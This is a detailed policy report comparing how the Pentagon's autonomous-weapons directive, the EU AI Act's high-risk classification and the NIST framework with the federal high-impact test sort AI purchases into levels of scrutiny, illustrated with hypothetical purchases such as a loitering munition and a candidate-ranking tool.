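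As a modest safeguard, the office must also put its use of an exemption in writing before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route it follows. The directive doesn't specify who decides that an exemption applies. The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of officials set up in 2023 to support the reviews, only advises on whether a weapon needs a review if an armed service or another part of the department asks.

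### Purchase E in two versions

Suppose a manufacturer offers the loitering munition in two versions with the same airframe and warhead. In one, an operator watches the video feed and picks each target, which the munition then follows and dives into. In the other, the operator draws a ten-kilometre square on a map and sets the munition to attack any tank of a certain model inside it.

| Question | Operator picks each target | Area search |
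|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon system? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its type exclude it? | No, because it guides itself after the operator's choice | No |
| Can it select and engage without an operator? | No | Yes, because a model of tank is not a specific target group |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, the one for semi-autonomous weapons | No, because it uses lethal force to attack, not to defend |
| Who has to approve it? | The ordinary acquisition authorities, with the exemption on file | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding |

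If the manufacturer combines both versions in one product, the whole product needs senior review, as shown in the right-hand column, even if the office promises to use only the operator-controlled mode. Adding a radio link that lets the operator call off an attack does not remove this requirement, because the munition would then be a supervised autonomous weapon that still fits neither of the exemptions for defence. If the office buys the operator-controlled version now and the manufacturer offers area search as a software update in two years, the update makes the weapon autonomous and the office then needs senior review.

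Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to decide whether each attack goes ahead. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone with an unused autonomous ability arguably meets both definitions. Because the exemption depends on intention, an office that relies on it should find out what prevents the drone from attacking without an operator's approval. If changing the settings in the field is enough to allow this, the exemption depends on the unit's discipline in leaving those settings alone.

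### A threshold that ignores the size of the harm

Area search moves E from the lightest route to the heaviest, even though the warhead and the people within its reach stay the same. In the terms used for scoring purchases, the directive measures influence, and only by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must review a small munition that searches for its own targets, but not a cruise missile with a warhead a hundred times larger if an officer has picked the building it will hit.

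Consequence plays a limited part in the approval process. Three of the exemptions apply only to attacks on equipment, and one of these requires non-lethal force. During the review, the Department of Defense also expects testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". But consequence doesn't determine which weapons the officials review. A ship's defensive gun is exempt, even though it could kill hundreds of people if it mistook an airliner for a missile.

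A threshold makes sense here because when a weapon selects its own targets, no person has looked at the particular object it is about to destroy, and a fault can repeat across every munition in a salvo before anybody notices. There are also few senior officials to carry out reviews, and a yes-or-no question gives programme offices a clearer answer than a score would. But a buyer would be wrong to treat "no senior review" as "low tier", because the operator-controlled version of E still fires a lethal warhead at whatever its operator picked, possibly on the advice of a tool like purchase D.

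### The public record of senior reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials were less forthcoming when DefenseScoop asked in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the process. The Pentagon would not comment on any particular system. One senior official said that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified.

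The zero in 2019 is hard to interpret because several explanations fit it. The technology may not have been ready, although Just Security points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s. The armed services may not have wanted such weapons. Or programme offices may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, in which case the directive influenced what they bought even though nobody applied for approval.

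Congress should know more than the public does about the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, because the defence secretary must report on them to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. Public statements are a poor substitute for these reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and its approval process exists for weapons that select targets without a human operator.

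### Whether the exemptions and the waiver empty the gate

Supporters of the 2023 version value it mainly for its clarity. It grew from 15 pages to 24, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the additions were helpful, especially a one-page flowchart and a working group that acts as a central clearing house. They also said the revision imposed no major new limits. An office that gets an early answer can avoid spending years on a design that the senior officials would reject. Approval before development also gives a programme some protection against doubts that surface late. The process may not be faster, though. The directive sets no deadline for the officials' decisions, and without a public record of reviews, outsiders can't tell how long one takes.

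The case against the gate is that a determined programme office can avoid it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intention, as the Altius shows. Unlike the exemption for defending bases and crewed ships, the one for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the defence to be "local" or to intercept a fast or massed attack. An office could argue that a drone which hunts missile launchers along a coast is defending the uncrewed boats offshore. That might well be a misreading, but the office makes the initial judgement itself and need not ask the working group. An office can also seek a waiver in an emergency, when commanders are most likely to want an untried weapon.

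The exemptions seem to be a more serious weakness than the waivers. A waiver requires a request from a senior official, a decision by the deputy secretary and now a notice to Congress, while an exemption requires only a document in the programme's own file, which the law on waivers doesn't oblige anyone to show to Congress. Still, calling the approval gate "empty" goes too far. An area-search munition like E can't honestly qualify for an exemption, and weapons that do qualify must still undergo ordinary testing and legal review.

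### The 2026 revision and the Senate's proposal

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner that week, still described the update as forthcoming. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, though it could have finished a revision without releasing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress may learn of a new version before the public does. For now a programme office has to work from the 2023 text, and a contract for a weapon like E should allow for the rules to change.

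The short deadline worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask whether anyone had analysed the risks of a hasty rewrite, and how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on US troops. Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. For the new text, Just Security proposes a sharper definition of "specific target group", while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that commands the munitions.

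The number of weapons needing approval will probably rise whatever the wording. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build up such weapons rapidly. The three senior officials who must approve each new autonomous weapon twice could become a bottleneck, which would make the exemptions and the waiver more tempting.

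The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to write the review into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing it without Congress. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which the committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The text would also set criteria for testing and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing would fall to an office facing deep budget cuts. The text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee supports wider use of the technology and urges the department to "maximize uses" of it.

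The text would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like, and the controls indeed don't specify how long an officer should think. But they could matter a great deal for purchase E, because one attraction of area search is that the munition keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. An operator can't supervise or stop a munition that no signal reaches. If Congress adopted the committee's terms and the Pentagon read them strictly, that version of E might need a different design.

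By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December, and Congress had yet to vote on it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The final wording may differ from what the Senate committee approved in June, so a programme office should check the review, exemptions and waiver in the enacted law before relying on an exemption.

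## The EU AI Act's high-risk list and its exceptions

The candidate-ranking tool (purchase B) does not go through the Pentagon's approval gate, but it belongs to the most strictly regulated class of AI systems that the EU AI Act allows. The Pentagon's test is whether an operator or the weapon picks the target. European lawmakers listed the uses in which they thought AI could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. A system's class mostly depends on whether its purpose is on that list.

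Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, so a public buyer is normally a deployer.

### The classes and the two routes into "high-risk"

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Some other systems carry only transparency duties; a chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The law imposes almost nothing on the rest, which is most AI.

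One way an AI system qualifies as high-risk is through product safety. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. Software in a surgical robot is a typical case.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this route when it amended the Act in July. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would not normally count as a safety component, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would.

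The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Five of them matter most to public buyers.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates; deciding on promotion, dismissal or terms of work; allocating tasks by personal traits; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services; sorting emergency calls and setting priorities for the response (also credit scoring, and life and health insurance) |
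| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim or an offender; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling people during investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; detecting or identifying people, other than by checking travel documents |

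The remaining areas are biometrics, education, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it does not qualify as high-risk by this route, however much harm it could do.

A public body can't avoid the list by outsourcing the work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a private firm acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates an activity to it or asks for its help in specific cases. An accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so its system is not a law enforcement system.

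### The Article 6(3) exception, step by step

A use listed in Annex III is presumed to be high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets the provider show why a system should not be classed that way. If the provider succeeds, the system leaves the high-risk class even though its use remains on the list.

The provider should first check whether the system profiles people, because profiling rules out the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Using people's age or height to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but simply grouping them by age or height may not be.

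If there is no profiling, the system has to meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table follow the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Pointing out contradictions in a completed report | Replacing an official's decision with a substantially different one |
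| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, so that an official can review the odd ones | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new outcome |
| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The first and last conditions overlap, but a preparatory task must come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it.

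All four conditions are meant to pick out systems that don't influence the substance of a decision. Lawmakers judged the consequences of the decisions when they wrote the list, so the conditions don't cover them. The European Commission says there is no separate test of whether a system poses a significant risk, so a system that meets one condition can leave the high-risk class even if some risk remains.

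The provider can make the downgrade without outside approval, but must put its assessment in writing before the system goes on sale. The document describes the system's purpose and explains which listed use it falls under, which condition the provider relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, can demand to see the document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

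The provider must also register the downgraded system in a public EU database. The EU kept this duty in 2026 but shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database, and it is worth checking, but a contracting officer who wants the provider's reasons should ask for the full written assessment in the solicitation.

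### What the draft guidelines add

The European Commission wants the exception's conditions read narrowly because the exception removes protections for people's rights. Three other points in the draft would rule out common arguments for a downgrade.

One such argument is that a person makes the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, a human check does not by itself change the system's class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if that oversight exempted a system from the class. The human role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to finished work. Under Military Standard 882E, by contrast, a human check with independent safeguards can lower the software's control category.

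A provider might also divide a system into modules that each look harmless. If a vendor sells one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job description, and a third that sorts the results, the Commission would judge all three together, because their joint output influences who gets an interview. It would treat AI agents that pass work to one another the same way. A module can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision.

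The third argument relies on a disclaimer. If a vendor's terms of service forbid use in hiring but its brochure shows a recruiter ranking applicants, the European Commission would go by the overall presentation and treat the product as high-risk. It would do the same with a general-purpose assistant that a vendor promotes for practically any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, at least where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

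Vendors will probably respond by writing clear exclusions into all their materials, which could leave public buyers worse off. A buyer who takes a product that is not high-risk and changes its purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor normally has to help by supplying documentation, known limitations and access for testing. Under the 2026 amendments, however, it does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A personnel office that starts ranking applicants with its general office assistant could therefore have to produce technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

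The Commission's draft doesn't always read the exceptions narrowly. In one example, a supervisor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving finished human work. But a suspicion is hardly a finished assessment, and judging a student's behaviour from personal data looks very much like profiling. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example until it appears in a final text.

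The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national regulators are likely to follow the guidelines, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, so a provider that departs from them should keep a record of its reasons.

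### What high-risk status requires

The table gives the main duties for a high-risk system on the Annex III list. Buyers can check the details in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

| Subject | The provider must | A public deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (except for critical infrastructure) |
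| Data | Train and test on relevant, sufficiently representative data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system | Follow the instructions for use and monitor the system |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Give the job to trained people with the authority to do it |
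| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Registration | Assess conformity with the rules, apply the CE mark and register the system | Refuse to use an unregistered system, and register its own use |
| Faults | Monitor the system after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents | Suspend use if the system appears dangerous, and tell the provider and the regulator |
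| People affected | Give deployers clear instructions, including known limitations | Tell workers and the people it makes decisions about, and explain individual decisions on request |

For most listed uses, including employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list for which outside assessment bodies have a role. A CE mark on a ranking tool therefore records the vendor's declaration that the tool complies and is not evidence of independent testing.

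The deployer is responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The public body has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It also has to identify the specific harms those people could suffer, and explain how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. An office that has written a good decision statement already has much of this information.

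The body sends the results to the regulator, but nobody has to approve them, and the Act sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable. The 2026 amendments let the deployer refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. They also require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the task. This will save time, but it also makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking much about the particular system.

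### Dates and the long grace period

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Annex III list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route, partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

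A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, when both the provider and the deployer must comply.

So a ministry could lawfully buy a ranking tool in 2029, more than a year after the rules took effect, even if nobody had yet carried out any of the duties in the table for that tool. The grace period also gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements. A buyer can avoid most of these problems by writing the duties into the contract now. For a five-year contract signed in early 2027, this is almost essential because the 2030 deadline falls within its term.

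### The exclusion for military and national security use

Article 2(3), as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, whatever type of organisation uses them. If armed forces buy the intelligence summariser, the targeting tool and the loitering munition (purchases C to E) only for military work, all three are outside the Act and have no risk class under it.

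Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasons for excluding military and national security systems. National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states and has its own operational needs and rules. For military systems, lawmakers considered international law the better framework. These reasons concern who has the power to regulate, and they don't imply that military errors do less harm.

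The military exception covers only uses that are exclusively military. If a vendor sells an image-recognition product to both an army and a police force, the vendor must comply with the Act, although the army's military use stays outside it. If an army lends a purely military tool to another agency for civilian work, that agency must make sure the tool complies. Even brief civilian use brings a tool under the Act, a lawyer told Tech Policy Press in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*.

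However, not every use the Act covers is high-risk. Suppose the army has software that finds people in drone video and lends it to border guards, who use it to detect people crossing at night. That use is on the high-risk list, under migration and borders, so the border agency would face the full set of high-risk duties once they apply. It might struggle to meet them if the army trained the software on classified video and can't share the documentation. If a forestry service borrowed the same software to look for fallen trees, the Act would cover that use too, but it isn't on the list.

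The Act excludes national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog points out that the two are hard to separate in practice. The Commission wants this exclusion read narrowly too. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission stressed in its earlier guidance on the bans that a broad reading of the exclusions would undermine the Act's protections.

### Purchase B in a defence ministry

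Suppose a European defence ministry wants to use the candidate-ranking tool to hire civilian staff, such as accountants, cooks and building managers. The ministry's lawyers first have to establish whether the tool is an AI system under the Act, which requires that it infer its outputs from the data it receives. A model trained on past hiring decisions meets this requirement, but a points formula that a personnel officer wrote by hand probably doesn't, so the Act would not cover it.

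The Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on which organisation uses it, so the defence ministry's lawyers would have a weak case for applying it to a tool for hiring accountants. Hiring an accountant is an ordinary employment decision, and a vendor that also sells the tool to banks has not put it on the market exclusively for defence. The lawyers would have a much stronger case for a tool that selects only soldiers. If the ministry used one tool for both soldiers and civilians, the Act would still cover the civilian use.

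Next, the lawyers check the bans. If the tool also infers candidates' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace very likely applies. Extra oversight can't fix this, so the ministry has to buy a version without that feature, which is legal. The product-safety route doesn't apply, because recruitment software is not a regulated product.

The tool is on the Annex III list, under recruitment for new staff and under promotion for existing staff. The draft guidelines contain an almost identical example, a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" and leaves them free to override it. The European Commission classes that example as high-risk because recruiters use the rankings as a primary input.

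The vendor could still try to claim the exception, but none of its conditions fits. Ranking candidates means judging their merit, so it is not a narrow procedural task. No human has completed an assessment that the tool could improve or compare with earlier ones. Scoring each applicant goes well beyond preparation. Even if a condition did fit, the bar on profiling would rule out the exception, because the tool evaluates personal data to predict how people will perform at work.

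Purchase B is therefore high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems apply to it from 2 December 2027. If the vendor sold the same model before that date and has not significantly changed it, the deadline is 2 August 2030. The ministry must complete its fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and inform staff and their representatives before using it for promotions.

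If the tool only copied degrees and employment dates from CVs into a searchable database, the draft guidelines would let the vendor classify it as not high-risk. A later update that sorted the database by "relevance" would almost certainly make it high-risk, so the ministry should require the vendor to announce such changes in advance.

### For and against a fixed list

Everyone who reads a fixed list reaches the same classification. Two ministries that scored purchase B for consequence might reasonably disagree about how bad it is to lose a chance at a job, and the one with the more urgent vacancy would have a motive to score it lower. The Act settles that question by basing the class on the tool's purpose, so a rejected applicant, a rival vendor or a regulator can work out the class without seeing a score sheet. Scoring is weakest when it relies on a buyer's promise that busy recruiters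 will think hard about every ranking, and under the list that promise can't lower the class.

The case against the list is that it can only cover harms lawmakers foresaw. An error by the spare-parts forecaster (purchase A) could ground a fleet of civilian rescue helicopters and lead to deaths, but stock forecasting is not on the list. The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. Military logistics would be outside the Act even if the list were extended. The list also has no degrees of risk, so a tool that shortlists summer interns gets the same class as one that decides whether a family keeps its housing benefit.

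The list is also less clear about borderline cases than its supporters suggest. The Commission needed nearly 150 pages to explain the Annex III uses alone. Most of the hard cases depend on how much the system influences a decision, a question the list was supposed to spare people from arguing about.

These objections are strong against using the list as a complete sorting rule but weak against using it as a minimum. A public buyer loses nothing by treating every use on the list as high-risk and then scoring all other uses by consequence. But a buyer who treats every unlisted use as low tier would give the rescue helicopters' forecaster no more scrutiny than a spell-checker.

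## The NIST framework and the US federal high-impact test

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes the AI Risk Management Framework as "use-case agnostic". The framework leaves each organisation to scale its effort to the risk it will accept, and has no list of uses like the EU's or approval threshold like the Pentagon's. The binding high-impact test for US agencies sorts uses of AI into two classes.

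### The four functions

The framework's core is 72 short statements, called subcategories, about what an organisation should have in place. NIST groups them under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They are not a checklist, and an organisation with few resources can select from them. Only a few affect how much scrutiny a particular purchase gets. The table quotes these from NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*.

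| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories that scale the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability | 1.3: determine "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance" |
| Map | Describes the use, its setting and its possible effects | 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented"; 5.1: record the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" |
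| Measure | Tests the system and monitors it | 1.1: start with "the most significant AI risks"; 2.6: show that remaining safety risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks | 1.1: decide "whether its development or deployment should proceed"; 1.2: set priorities by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods" |

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The organisation writes down its tolerance, estimates the potential impact of each use, and puts more effort into uses whose estimated impact is high relative to that tolerance. It can stop either after mapping, before it has spent much on tests, or under "manage", when it has the results.

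NIST sets one limit for all organisations. They should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and resume only when they can manage the risk.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed "Implementation Tiers", but version 1.0 of the framework doesn't include them. The tiers concerned whether an organisation had enough engineers, tools and procedures to manage its risks, not how dangerous its AI systems were.

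### Profiles and the coming revision

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting, and NIST does not prescribe a template for it. An organisation could write one for hiring and reuse it whenever it buys a recruitment tool. Other profiles cover things that many sectors share, such as large language models or the purchasing process. An organisation can also describe its current practice in one profile and its goal in another, then plan its work around the gaps between them.

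NIST's main web page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST is also revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. The instruction affects passages such as those on diverse teams, but none of the subcategories in the table mentions the subjects to be removed, so a tier scheme built on those subcategories should remain usable unless NIST makes wider changes.

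ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's newer draft method for building AI evaluations, which has four stages and also leaves each organisation to choose its own objectives.

### A four-tier scheme for the parts forecaster

Suppose an air force wants to buy the spare-parts forecaster (purchase A) for its transport fleet. The figures and tiers here are invented, but the steps follow the framework.

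The air force first sets its tolerance at a loss of 400 aircraft-days from a single bad forecast, where an aircraft-day is one aircraft grounded for one day. It then estimates the impact. A forecast that badly underestimates demand for a critical part would leave the depot 20 parts short. According to the depot's records, three in ten missing parts of this kind ground an aircraft, for 20 days on average. The expected loss is 20 parts × 0.3 × 20 days, or 120 aircraft-days. The likelihood in this calculation is the chance that a missing part grounds an aircraft. The calculation leaves out the forecaster's error rate because nobody has tested the forecaster yet.

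| Tier | Expected loss from one bad forecast | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than a quarter of the tolerance | Writes a decision statement and reviews the results once a year |
| 2 | From a quarter of the tolerance up to all of it | Also tests the forecaster on past demand that the vendor has not seen, and compares forecasts with actual orders every month |
| 3 | More than the tolerance | Also tests it on sudden surges in demand, brings in a reviewer from outside the programme office, and reduces the expected loss to within the tolerance before relying on it |
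| 4 | Any amount, if somebody could die or suffer serious injury | Also runs it alongside the old method for a season, then asks a senior official whether to proceed |

A loss of 120 aircraft-days is 30% of the tolerance, so the forecaster belongs in tier 2.

A second air force has the same aircraft, records and forecaster, but will accept a loss of only 100 aircraft-days. Its expected loss is 120% of that tolerance, so the forecaster belongs in tier 3. The air force has to pay for the surge tests and the outside reviewer, and it might keep ten extra parts in reserve, which would halve the expected loss to 60 aircraft-days. Both air forces have followed the framework, because each documented a tolerance, estimated likelihood and magnitude, and matched its effort to the result. A buyer therefore can't copy another organisation's tier, even for an identical product.

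### Does the framework permit any answer?

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because it thinks acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. Laws, norms, priorities and resources all affect it, and they change. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's rules where these exist, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance. This seems right as far as it goes, since it is hard to imagine one figure that would suit an air force, a hospital and a bank.

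But a third air force could set its tolerance at 4,000 aircraft-days. The expected loss would be 3% of that, so the forecaster would drop to tier 1 and the paperwork would still be in order. The only objection would be that the tolerance isn't "reasonable", and nobody enforces that requirement. An office could also work out the loss first and then pick a convenient tolerance. NIST warns that people can game risk measurements and that the framework alone won't create the right incentives.

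An organisation's willingness to accept a risk is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a purchase needs when the risk falls on somebody else. An air force suffers most of the harm when its own transport aircraft are grounded, so it has a reason to set its risk tolerance honestly. When a personnel office buys the candidate-ranking tool (purchase B), rejected applicants suffer most of the harm, but the tolerance is set by the office, which wants to fill its vacancies.

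Senior officials can limit the problem by setting tolerances before any purchase is proposed. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, explains why it is useful to combine risks recorded at lower levels into a single profile for the whole enterprise. A senior official might then notice that one office tolerates forty times as much loss as another. But if senior officials also want the system quickly, an outside rule is probably the only real check.

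### "Principal basis" and the federal definition

US agencies have such a rule. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually cited as M-25-21, sets out how agencies should identify and manage high-impact AI. Vought issued it as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and he gave separate instructions on buying AI.

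The definition of high-impact AI has two halves. The AI's output must be "a principal basis" for what the agency decides or does, and the result must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
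- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

A use must satisfy both halves of the definition, the first on influence and the second on consequence. A use with catastrophic consequences can therefore fall outside the class if its influence is low enough. Military Standard 882E has a floor for catastrophic harm that this definition lacks.

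Vought doesn't define "principal basis", but he writes "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so an output can presumably count even when officials also rely on other things. He says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and that AI used in a high-impact area doesn't qualify if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

The fullest official reading of "principal basis" comes from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) looks at where the justification for a decision actually comes from. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official studies the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion, but it is a principal basis if officials merely ratify it, even when the written procedure calls for a review.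 Kupor consulted OMB, but the reading is only OPM's view, and agencies make their own determinations. On this reading, purchase B is high-impact as long as nobody reads the applications below the cut-off.

### The presumed uses and who may downgrade them

Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits, risk assessments in policing and immigration, and the movements of robots and vehicles that could badly injure someone. They also include screening, hiring and promoting federal employees, which covers purchase B. The list does not cover purchase A in most settings. But it includes safety-critical functions of emergency services, so it might cover a forecaster for rescue helicopters if the forecaster's output largely decides what the depot stocks. The EU's list does not cover that forecaster.

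The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency still has to apply the definition to everything else. Oddly, the presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the categories, so a use has to meet half of the definition before it is presumed high-impact. An official could argue that a tool with modest influence was never on the list and needs no paperwork. Kupor takes the safer approach for résumé screening and ranking by first presuming that these uses are high-impact and then asking whether the output is a principal basis, so somebody has to write down the answer.

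An "appropriate agency official" can downgrade a use presumed to be high-impact by sending a written determination to the agency's chief AI officer. The official doesn't need permission, and Vought doesn't require the official to work outside the office that wants the tool. The chief AI officer can reverse the determination at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The buyer makes this decision, whereas the EU gives it to the provider.

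### Minimum practices, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

A high-impact use has to meet seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and possible harms; get comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system; have a named person sign to accept the risk |
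| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output of the particular system |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

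An agency without access to a vendor's code or model can test by querying the service, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and collecting the results. The second method is hard to reconcile with Vought's purchasing instructions, which call for keeping test data hidden from the vendor.

Only the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Vought gives no maximum size or length for a pilot.

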